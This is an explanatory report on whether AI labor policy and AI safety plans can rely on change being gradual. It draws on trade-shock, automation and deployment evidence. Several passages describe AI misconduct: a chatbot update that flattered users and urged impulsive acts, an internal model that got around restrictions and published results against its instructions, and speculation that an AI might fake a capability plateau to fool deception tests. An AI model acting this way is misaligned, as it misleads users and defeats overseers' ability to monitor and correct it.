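# Gradual Change as a Premise of AI Labor Policy and AI Safety Strategy

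## What it means for a plan to depend on gradual change

Many plans for handling the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) call for watching what happens and then responding. In labor policy, governments retrain workers after their jobs have changed or disappeared. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, companies release their systems in steps and use what they learn from each release to correct the next. Investigators draw lessons from accidents, and legislators wait for evidence before they write rules. These plans work only if change is slow and visible enough for people and institutions to respond in time. This assumption is the gradual-change premise. Whether it holds depends largely on the response lag, the time between the first sign of a problem and when a remedy takes effect.

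### Two plans that wait for a signal

The United States long ran a retraining scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. After losing their jobs, workers had to wait for a petition to the Department of Labor, an investigation and a certification before they could enter a training program with income support. Petitions surged when Congress changed the scheme in 2009. In the following quarter, the department took an average of 153 days to process one, nearly four times the legal limit, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Training then took more time, and a worker could draw unemployment benefit and training support for up to 130 weeks in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015*.

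The second case took five days. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Staff finished the rollout on Friday and watched early use for two days. By Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates.

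The plan for laid-off workers and the plan for a chatbot's behavior toward users both relied on correcting problems after they appeared. The Labor Department's role began only once a worker had lost a job. OpenAI tested its update before release, but the results looked good, so the correction came only after the public was using it.

### The response loop

Both cases go through five steps:

1. A signal appears.
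2. Someone recognizes it as the sign of a problem.
3. Someone with the authority to act decides what to do.
4. An organization carries out the remedy.
5. The remedy takes effect.

Economists worked out most of this long ago for recessions. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings Institution paper, quotes Milton Friedman on three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. The five-step loop divides Friedman's middle lag in two, because a legislature can pass a retraining law long before the first class meets. Friedman also counts from when the need arises, while the response lag counts from the first sign of a problem. A problem that stays hidden for a year therefore grows for a year before anyone could have begun to respond.

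The slow step differs from one policy to the next. *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a chapter of Gregory Mankiw's macroeconomics textbook, distinguishes the "inside lag" between a shock and the policy action from the "outside lag" between the action and its influence on the economy. American tax and spending changes have a long inside lag because both houses of Congress and the president must agree. A central bank can change interest rates in less than a day, but economists think the change does not affect economic activity for about six months, so deciding faster would barely shorten the total delay. Mankiw compares policymakers to the pilot of a large ship, which turns long after the rudder moves. A remedy that arrives late may also have the wrong effect, as when a stimulus takes effect during a boom or a retraining course prepares people for an occupation that has shrunk by the time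 they graduate.

The loop can also stop when there are plenty of signals but no one has the power to decide. Trade Adjustment Assistance lost its authority to take on new cases in 2022. USW's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2022), a steelworkers' union fact sheet last updated in December 2024, counts 995 waiting petitions covering 150,058 workers, with no further investigation permitted.

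Some policies avoid the problem by making the decision in advance. When a recession begins, more people claim unemployment insurance, and total payments rise without a vote in Congress. Mankiw describes these "automatic stabilizers" as fiscal policy with no inside lag, though someone still has to design them before the recession.

### Five claims inside one premise

"Gradual" is a loose word, and the premise contains at least five separate claims:

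- **No large jumps.** Each stage lies close to the one before it.
- **Slow pace.** The change is slow relative to the response lag.
- **Early visibility.** People can see the effects while they are still small.
- **Resemblance.** Small failures are like the large ones, so that lessons transfer.
- **Reversibility.** People can undo their mistakes.

It is easy to hear all five when someone says that change will be gradual. But each of them can hold while another fails.

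Covid-19 spread through Europe in early 2020 without sudden jumps, but still too fast for governments to see whether a measure was working before cases had multiplied. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases doubled every 3 days on average before governments imposed restrictions. A new restriction typically took at least 9 days to show an effect in the figures, because infected people took that long to develop symptoms and reach a hospital. At that growth rate, cases rise eightfold in 9 days. In Britain, officials told people with symptoms to isolate from March 13, and daily confirmed cases kept climbing at the old rate for about 9 days. Until then, nobody could tell from the case counts whether the measure was working or the country needed a harsher one.

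Early aviation, by contrast, improved slowly but still produced a sudden jump. The first airplanes of 1903 flew hundreds of feet, and their speed and range then improved year by year. Yet the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when the first non-stop flight made the trip at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that an airplane had no crossing time until it could fly some 1,600 miles, so years of small gains in speed entered the record all at once. A shipping company that followed aircraft range would have had more than a decade of warning, while one that followed only crossing times would have had none.

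The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State showed visible signs of trouble early, but they did not prepare anyone for the motion that destroyed it. Farquharson, the engineer who studied the bridge, later said that he and his colleagues knew something was wrong "from the night of the day the bridge opened", according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. He measured the vertical waves in the deck, and in October 1940 engineers tied down the side spans with cables. On November 7 the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute when the motion slowed to 12 times a minute and became a twist, tilting the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other until it collapsed. The twisting "had not happened before", according to Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*.

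Lessons from a failure can also transfer even when the failure can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited group of staff used internally and that got around restrictions in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Better results on those tests went with safer behavior in later use, so the small failures did resemble the ones that would have followed. But the model had also posted a research result on a public website against its instructions. Staff took the post down quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. This caused no harm, but if the result had been dangerous, the lesson would have come too late to prevent it.

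OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025 was reversible, but its sycophancy was hard to see while few users had the update. Before the launch, OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the comparison relied partly on users' approval, which flattery tends to win.

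Each plan depends on some of these claims more than others. A retraining scheme can handle a sudden plant closure, which is a jump, as long as closures stay rare, but it fails if occupations disappear faster than courses can prepare people for new ones. Learning from accidents requires small accidents that people survive and that resemble the large one they are meant to help prevent. It can still work when change is fairly fast if investigators are quick.

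### Smooth change can be fast

Of the five claims, people most easily confuse the claim that progress has no jumps with the claim that it is slow. The AI safety literature calls progress without jumps continuity, and the clearest short account is Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Kulveit draws two cliffs. One is a step function, a flat line that breaks off and resumes higher up with no points in between. The other is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance, although it has points all the way up.

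Those points matter to Kulveit because they represent AI systems that would actually exist, such as fairly general systems with strong limits, or systems that tend to deceive people but are bad at it. Suppose a developer trains a large model and regularly tests it on "tripwires", tasks that check for deception. If progress is continuous, the model does not go from being very bad at deception to being lethal in a single training step. The developer sees the scores climb and can pause to try remedies on a system that is not yet dangerous. If progress comes in a true step, the developer has no such opportunity and has to succeed on the first attempt.

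One commenter under the post asked how a continuous rise from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours would differ in practice from a jump. (The commenter expected people to squander even two years, but thought thirty would be very different.) Kulveit answered that developers choose whether to continue training, so with fast enough oversight they could stop partway. Another commenter doubted that developers would know when to stop, since an AI with aims of its own might fake a plateau at about human level. A third argued that a continuous change is equivalent to a jump if it ends before people can complete an OODA loop, the military term for a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

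Kulveit's answer seems right for safeguards that work in minutes, such as an automatic halt to training, provided the tripwires cannot be fooled. It does not help slower institutions such as legislatures, for which a change that takes 24 hours is no different from a sudden one.

The term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and many writers have called it slow when they meant smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout instead of only near the end.

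In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress would have led one to expect, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) In a worked example from the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

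AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress on the earlier trend, and large if it equals more. Across 38 technological trends, it found ten events that clearly produced a large jump. The first nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so one should expect fewer than ten from 38 trends chosen at random. The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. Grace notes that it was roughly 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a curve that was already accelerating.

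This measure compares progress with its own past, so it doesn't show how fast progress is, which matters for a plan that has to respond in time. A quantity that has doubled every four months for years, and continues to do so, has a discontinuity of zero however large it becomes. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as a large discontinuity because the record height of buildings had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 meters to 13, but it hardly called for an emergency response. AI Impacts acknowledges that if AI sped up its own development, each step might be only a little faster than the last, with no strict discontinuity, and the result could still be "much like" one for the people living through it.

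### How much a problem grows during the lag

What a responder needs to know is how far the problem will have grown by the time the remedy works. If a quantity doubles every D months, a response lag of L months contains L/D doublings, and the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The European Covid-19 figures follow the same formula, with days in place of months, and 2^(9/3) is 8. For retraining, a lag of 24 months is a reasonable round number, well inside the 130 weeks of support that American workers could draw. The last column of the table uses an invented limit, which assumes that a region can cope as long as no more than 10 percent of its workers have lost an established job to the change. It gives the share at which the response has to begin for the remedy to take effect before the region reaches that limit.

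| Doubling time | Growth during a 24-month lag | Share of workers at which the response must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | about 1.6-fold | 6.3 percent |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 2.5 percent |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 0.16 percent |

Officials can wait until the problem is obvious if the doubling time is three years, but if it is four months, they would have to act when about one worker in 640 had lost a job to the change. Ordinary hiring and firing could easily hide losses that small. The claims about speed and early visibility are separate, but faster change makes early visibility harder to achieve.

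In the formula, growth depends only on the ratio of lag to doubling time, so halving the lag reduces growth as much as doubling the doubling time. At a four-month doubling time, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* reports a similar effect in a simulated epidemic. When officials in the model based their restrictions on test results 2 days old instead of 14, total cases fell by 80 percent, and the average level of restrictions also fell slightly.

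The formula assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity reaches 16 times its original size after 22.5 months. With a fixed doubling time of 12 months, it would have grown less than 4-fold by then. Some quantities also have a maximum. A share that starts at 2 percent of a workforce cannot grow 64-fold, because it would then be 128 percent.

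A more serious limit is that the formula describes only the quantity being measured, which may not track harm to society. Researchers report doubling times for things like AI test results and computing power, but a doubling in either does not mean twice as many lost jobs. Harm may lag far behind because firms take time to adopt new tools. It may also come suddenly when some ability passes a threshold, just as the Atlantic record jumped when aircraft gained enough range.

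Some organizations whose plans rely on gradual change have published part of the premise. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the company's stepwise releases on a "continuous world" in which developers learn from each system how to handle the next. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues at length that large jumps in AI capability are unlikely relative to computing power, research effort and data, but it explicitly makes no assumption about the pace in calendar time. An organization can thus defend continuity without addressing the response lag. For retraining schemes, staged releases, accident investigations and evidence-based laws, it matters whether their backers have stated and defended the gradual-change premise and, if so, which of the five claims they defend.

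## How long workers and regions took to adjust to trade shocks

Whether a change is slow enough depends on how long people take to adjust to it. Trade shocks provide some of the best measurements of that time. When imports surge or a government cuts tariffs, economists can compare, over the following decades, regions that made the affected goods with regions that didn't.

### What economists expected

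In the standard account, a worker who loses a job to imports finds another one in a different industry or town. Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *Trade Adjustment* (2014), set out a simple version with two industries, only one of which faces foreign competition. Demand for that industry's workers falls, and so do their wages. Some of them move to the other industry until people with similar skills earn the same in both. Workers who started in the exposed industry lose income only during this transition, though they lose more if switching is hard.

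Economists expected much the same of regions. People would leave a depressed town until its wages and employment were back in line with those elsewhere. *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021) summarizes the conventional view that losses would fade as affected workers changed industries, retired or died, while the gains from trade would persist. Retirement and death would take a long time to reduce the losses, so the speed of adjustment depended largely on how readily people moved.

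Few economists had measured how long workers and regions took to adjust to trade shocks, so the belief that losses would be brief was largely an assumption. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak noted in *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (2015) that the profession had traditionally paid little attention to the adjustment process and had used long-run models in which workers move without friction.

### Measuring the China shock

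China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 5 percent in 2000 and 12 percent in 2007. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and over the next six years American manufacturing jobs fell from 16.6 million to 13.9 million. Imports from China were only one cause of the decline, so researchers had to separate their effect from that of the other causes.

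*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure how workers and regions adjusted to trade shocks. It uses the payroll records that employers file for unemployment insurance, linked to census and tax data. The records cover nearly all private employees in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. The paper defines places as commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most residents also work.

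To measure a zone's exposure, they first divided each industry's increase in imports from China between 2000 and 2007 by the size of the American market for that industry's goods in 1991. They then averaged these figures across industries, weighting each by its share of the zone's jobs in 2000. In a hypothetical zone where a tenth of workers made furniture, Chinese furniture imports grew by 20 percent of the 1991 market, and no other local industry faced new competition, exposure would be 2 percent.

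Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of something, which would help domestic producers too. To isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China, the researchers used the growth of Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries. They also adjusted for each zone's share of jobs in manufacturing. The comparison is roughly between two industrial towns, one of which happened to make goods that China began to export.

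### Places recovered after a decade

The table compares a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average to an average zone. The first three rows give jobs as a share of the zone's working-age population in 2000, while the last row uses the population at the time.

| Difference in an exposed zone, in percentage points | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
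| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

In 2000, 10.6 percent of working-age adults had a manufacturing job, so a loss of 1.4 percentage points is about one in seven of those jobs. The losses were still accumulating in 2019, twelve years after the surge in imports had leveled off.

Other employers replaced only about 60 percent of the jobs lost in the first decade. After 2010 they hired quickly, mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and by 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than they had lost. The share of people with a job stayed lower because the population had grown faster than employment. However, the 2019 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery in that share.

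The new jobs paid less. More than 80 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs had been in the upper two thirds of the national earnings range, while 62 percent of the net gain was in the bottom third. Recovery also took longer for workers without a college degree, whose employment in exposed zones did not begin to rise again until 2015 and caught up with that of other zones only in 2019.

### The people who lost jobs mostly did not fill the new ones

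Using the payroll records, which identify each worker, Autor and colleagues found that the people taking jobs in hospitals and shops were mostly not the ones who had left the factories. Workers moving from manufacturing into other local industries account for 14 percent of the fall in manufacturing jobs and only 6 percent of the growth in other jobs.

Most of the growth came from two groups of newcomers, people who had been under 18 in 2000 and adults who had no recorded job that year. Many of these adults were immigrants taking their first job in the United States. The younger group began to arrive in large numbers about ten years after the shock. Compared with the existing workforce, the newcomers were more likely to be women, college graduates, immigrants or American-born Hispanics. Nearly all the net losses fell on American-born white and Black workers without a degree. Black workers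 held 9 percent of manufacturing jobs in 2000, yet those without a degree bore almost as large a share of the net losses as white workers without one.

Contrary to the models' predictions, fewer workers were leaving exposed zones for jobs elsewhere within two years of the shock, and the number was still lower in 2019. Fewer workers moved in as well. The researchers list possible reasons for staying, such as family ties, lack of money for a move, and housing that had become cheaper as the town declined. The places workers might have moved to may also have been losing jobs to the same imports. The data don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

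Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the employment rate in 2010 was almost one percentage point lower in exposed zones, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. Their earlier prospects did not return. Low and middle earners became less likely to rise into the top third of earners, and middle earners lost ground even if they kept a manufacturing job in the same zone. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers mostly stayed in the labor market without fully recovering their earnings, and aged in place while their communities changed around them.

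*Trade Adjustment* estimates lost pay using Social Security records for a 1 percent sample of American workers, grouped by the industry they worked in before the shock. It compares two manufacturing workers with similar histories, one in an industry more exposed to the shock than three quarters of manufacturing and the other in an industry less exposed than three quarters. From 1992 to 2007, the more exposed worker's total earnings were lower by an amount equal to 46 percent of initial annual pay.

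The loss averaged about 3 percent of initial pay a year over sixteen years, but it varied widely among workers. High-wage workers changed employers with little loss, often by leaving manufacturing. Low-wage workers mostly moved from one manufacturing industry to another, where they often faced Chinese competition again. For them, a shock that arrived over many years was in some ways worse than one that arrived all at once, because the next job could look safe when they took it.

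### Brazil's losses grew for twenty years

American imports from China rose for years, so it is hard to distinguish slow adjustment from the effects of continued import growth. Timing is easier to study in Brazil, where the government cut tariffs from an average of 30.5 percent to 12.8 percent between 1990 and 1995, then left them roughly stable. Protection changed little in farming and mining but fell by more than 30 percentage points in clothing and rubber, so the effect on a region depended on what it produced.

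*Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) followed people who had formal jobs (registered jobs with legal protections) just before the tariff cuts. It compared workers in regions whose average tariff cuts differed by 10 percentage points, about the gap between a hard-hit region and a lightly hit one. By 2010, workers who had started in the harder-hit region had spent 9.9 fewer months in formal work, compared with a sample average of 125 months since 1990. Their total formal earnings were lower by the equivalent of 1.8 years of their earlier pay.

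These gaps kept widening after the tariff cuts ended. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10, according to *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets*. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that the effect kept growing even after they accounted for each later event that might explain it, including currency devaluations, privatizations and the commodity boom.

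Their explanation is that capital leaves slowly. When demand in a region falls, its factories close gradually. As machines wear out over the years, their owners buy the replacements for plants elsewhere. The remaining workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their pay falls further. Firms also benefit from having other firms nearby, so as some leave, the rest become less productive. A Brazilian official who assumed in 1995 that the worst was over would have greatly underestimated the eventual damage.

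Workers from hard-hit regions were no more likely than others to take a formal job in another region, and *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* reports that the working-age population of these regions did not respond to the tariff cuts. Workers in local services lost about as much as those in industries that faced imports, but a program like America's Trade Adjustment Assistance would not have covered the service workers.

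The figures for formal work overstate the total loss because payroll records miss informal jobs. In the 1990s, more people in Brazil's hard-hit regions had no work at all than elsewhere in the country. By 2010 that difference had disappeared because informal employment had grown. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found no significant long-run fall in informal pay, but informal jobs lacked the protections that workers had in formal ones.

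### Adjustment at the pace of a generation

More than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs in American zones exposed to trade shocks came from young people who would have started in manufacturing in a less exposed zone but never did. Shrinking an industry this way is fairly painless, since nobody has to change occupation mid-career, but it is slow.

By a rough calculation, an industry that shrank only through retirement would take more than 20 years to halve. The working ages in the American study, 18 to 64, span 47 years. If workers were spread evenly across those ages, about 2 percent of them would pass the upper limit each year, so an industry that stopped hiring could shrink by about 2 percent of its original size a year without layoffs. Retirements could in principle have covered the jobs American manufacturing lost from 1991 to 2001, about 1 percent a year, but not the losses of about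 3 percent a year from 2001 to 2007. Real workforces are not so evenly spread, and people also quit for other reasons, but those who quit before retirement usually need another job.

Yet by the usual measures, the China shock was gradual. China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007, doubling about every three and a half years. At that rate, it would have grown only about 1.5-fold during a 24-month response lag. If gradual change were enough to ensure adjustment, American workers should have coped well.

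The response stalled partly because few people recognized the problem. Economists noticed China's export boom fairly early but were slower to see the harm. For nearly two decades after the boom began in the early 1990s, many economists and policymakers remained confident that American labor markets were adjusting, according to Autor and colleagues.

The national figures also concealed much more abrupt local events. Between 1991 and 2007, imports from China grew by an amount equal to about a third of the American market in toys, sports equipment and similar goods, but less than 1 percent of the market in food. Exposed workers lost their jobs largely because factories closed, which was sudden for them even when imports rose gradually.

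The difference between places and people also matters when choosing a measure to trigger policy. By 2019 the number of jobs in exposed zones had fully recovered, but the earnings of the original workers had not. A program that stopped paying once local employment recovered would have stopped too early for the people who lost the most.

### Why Germany lost fewer jobs

Germany also faced a surge of Chinese imports, but it lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States or Britain. *Places versus people*, which reviews the research, points to exports as one reason. German firms greatly increased their sales to China, while American and British exports grew little. German manufacturers also gained jobs by using cheaper Chinese parts, an effect that researchers did not find in the United States, Britain or France.

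So adjustment depended both on how fast imports rose and on whether other employers were growing. Strong exports helped protect total employment in Germany, but they did less for workers in the industries that competed with Chinese goods, whose earnings grew more slowly than those of similar workers elsewhere in the economy.

### Objections to the trade evidence

Some economists object that these studies leave out the gains from trade. Chinese imports lowered prices for consumers across the country, including in the towns that lost factories. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The China Shock* (2016), accept that consumers benefited and consider the costs of adjustment along with those benefits. Cheaper goods do not help a laid-off furniture worker adjust any faster, but they may well make the country better off on balance, and they weaken the case for having blocked the imports.

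Economists disagree about the effect on national employment. The American estimates compare exposed zones with less exposed ones, so they leave out effects shared equally by all zones and cannot be added up to a national total. Feenstra and colleagues concluded in 2019 that globalization had on net increased American manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the large fall in manufacturing jobs in that period. The dispute does not affect the evidence on how long exposed places and workers took to recover, as long as that evidence is read as a comparison with less exposed ones.

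*Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) notes that earlier research assumed the effects of imports stay within each commuting zone, though they probably spill over into others. Comparing zones would therefore understate the damage if a factory closure also costs jobs in neighboring zones, or overstate it if those zones gain from the closure.

Regional trade shocks may not be a good guide to the effects of AI. More than 90 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports were in the most exposed third of manufacturing, and the losses clustered in particular towns. AI could instead affect many occupations in every region at once. This might be easier to bear in one respect, because the losses would not drain the tax revenue and public services of a few towns, as import competition did. Workers would have no unaffected region to move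 to, but this would matter less than the standard models imply, because few workers displaced by imports moved.

American areas exposed to trade shocks recovered because hospitals, schools and shops were hiring, and because young people and immigrants could start work there instead of in factories. If AI reduced the hiring of beginners in many occupations at the same time, it would block the way most of this adjustment happened.

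## How long workers took to adjust to automation and mass layoffs

American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports could at least look for similar work at another manufacturer, but automation can eliminate an entire occupation. The clearest historical example is the American telephone operator, because a machine took over one well-defined job at different times in different cities.

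### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job, most of them for AT&T, then the country's largest employer. Over the next two decades, AT&T's local companies gave callers dial telephones and replaced most operators with mechanical switches. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

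Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the uneven timing of these changeovers to measure their effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The researchers used company records and local newspapers to date the first changeover in 261 of some 2,850 smaller cities, which usually switched all at once. The other cities had no changeover by 1940 and served as the comparison. Larger cities tended to automate earlier, so the researchers adjusted for population. They also checked that employment in the cities that switched had not already been moving differently.

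After a changeover to automation, the number of young operators in a city fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time. But because up to 40 percent of operators left each year, many women held the job at some point. Automation may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of women in the most affected cohorts.

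The researchers followed about 27,000 incumbent operators from one census to the next. Because women often changed their surnames when they married, the researchers traced them using family trees that descendants had compiled online. They compared the operators with women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods who had also been working.

Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from cities that had not, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. The women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less on average, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

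Many of these women lost their careers even though they had warning of the change. Regulators had to approve it, newspapers reported it, and telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the operators. A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the changeover, 51 of them had jobs, including 18 at the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

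The young women who came after them did much better. In cities that had automated, the share of women aged 16 to 25 with a job was almost exactly what one would expect from the comparison cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more became waitresses, at lower pay. But the margin of error is wide enough that, by the usual statistical standard, the study cannot quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, and the wage comparison cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

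Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the recovery to employers who found new uses for the available workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Doctors and lawyers, for instance, may have wanted stenographers earlier but been unable to compete with the telephone company for workers. The recovery depended on employers being able to hire. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after a changeover. It also appears to have fallen in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where employers mostly hired men.

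The change was also much slower for the country than for any one city. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and the last exchange switched in 1978. In a companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so the company had to reorganize around the new machines before it could use them. So at any one time, only some cities were losing their operators, and the rest of the economy in those cities was mostly unchanged.

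Feigenbaum and Gross are fairly optimistic about automation today, partly because they expect most of it to happen over longer periods, which would give future workers more time to choose their education and early careers. Their study does not test this premise of gradual change. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of one occupation when other employers are hiring.

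### Industrial robots

Other employers made up less of the losses when the machines were industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effects across American commuting zones after 1990. Its method was much like the one economists used for Chinese imports, but was based on how far robotics had advanced in each industry.

One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a zone with 100,000 adults, of whom 60,000 work, that would be 60 more robots. About 200 fewer people would have jobs than in an otherwise similar zone without those robots, or more than three fewer per robot.

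The zones that later became most exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other zones before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to robots was only weakly related to exposure to Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring or the decline of routine jobs, so the estimate probably doesn't reflect one of those instead. Their working paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

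Like the regional trade estimates, these figures compare places rather than follow individual workers, so they cannot show how long a person displaced by a robot took to find other work. They do show that replacing workers with machines can lower employment in a whole area. The telephone study found such a decline only in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing or suffered most in the Depression.

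### Why some transitions take a generation

New technology also creates jobs, and how quickly workers recover depends partly on whether they can move into them. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in which American employers' demand for certain kinds of work rose suddenly. After 1900, electricity and the assembly line increased the demand for machinists, toolmakers and other manufacturing workers. After 1980, information and communication technologies, such as computers, increased the demand for instructors, scientists and managers.

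The researchers used census records for men aged 16 to 64. They counted an occupation as more exposed to a new technology if more of its workers were in industries that used the technology heavily. They compared growth in more exposed and less exposed occupations.

| In the more exposed occupations | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Computers and communications, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative employment | Rose quickly, by 1920 | Rose only after 2000 |
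| Relative wages | Changed little up to 1930 | Rose quickly by 1990, then slowly fell back |
| Workers aged 30 and over | Moved in | Did not move in |
| Employment response of workers under 30, compared with older workers | 21 percent larger | 124 percent larger |

Wages in the occupations exposed to computers rose in the 1980s, well before employment did. Employers apparently wanted more of these workers and could not get them. If the computer transition had been slower because firms took a long time to adopt computers, wages should have risen slowly too.

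Adão and colleagues think the main reason is what they call skill specificity, the degree to which the growing jobs need skills that people in other jobs do not have. They scored each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The occupations that gained from computers differed much more from the rest of the economy than the manufacturing occupations had. A farm laborer in 1900 could learn factory work more easily than a machine operator in 1980 could become a scientist. (The researchers had no full task data for 1900, so they applied the modern scores to both periods and assumed that the ranking of occupations had not changed much.)

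They then built a model to show how this affects the speed of adjustment. It contains two kinds of work, and a new technology makes one of them more productive:

1. Employers want more of the improved kind of work, and its wage rises.
2. Experienced workers move into it if their existing skills are useful enough there.
3. Young people who are about to start work look at the wages they can expect over a whole career, and choose which skills to learn.
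4. As older workers retire and young ones replace them, employment shifts toward the improved work and its wage advantage shrinks.

If skills transfer easily, most of the movement happens in step 2. Experienced workers fill the new jobs at once, which keeps the wage from rising much and gives young people little reason to choose differently from their elders. If skills do not transfer, experienced workers stay where they are, the wage stays high enough to draw in young people, and the economy adjusts only as one generation replaces another.

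The paper measures slowness by how much of the eventual change workers can expect to miss if they are already in the labor market when the technology arrives. Let s(t) be the share of the change that is complete after t years, and suppose that workers leave the labor market at a constant rate d. The expected share they miss is then

1 − ∫ s(t) · d · e^(−dt) dt,

with the integral running over all future years. The term d · e^(−dt) gives the probability that a worker leaves at around year t.

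Suppose that skills do not transfer at all, so only new entrants adjust, and that every new cohort adjusts by the same amount. The share of the change that is complete is then the share of the workforce that has turned over, 1 − e^(−dt), and the formula gives exactly one half for any value of d. The paper assumes that d is 1/36, which means that a worker aged 29 expects to work until 65 and that half of the workforce turns over in about 25 years.

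The full model gives a similar result for the computer transition. Workers already in the workforce in 1980 could expect to miss about half of the adjustment. For manufacturing after 1900, with skills that transfer very easily, workers could expect to see nearly all of it. Making skills moderately transferable cuts the missed share to about a quarter and reduces the welfare loss from slow adjustment by about a third.

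The model reproduces both transitions well, but that is because the researchers chose different values for how easily workers could move in each. They acknowledge that they have not shown how much of that difference comes from the tasks themselves. Other barriers could also have kept older workers out of computer-intensive jobs, although many of them, such as the cost of moving from farms to cities, were probably higher in 1900.

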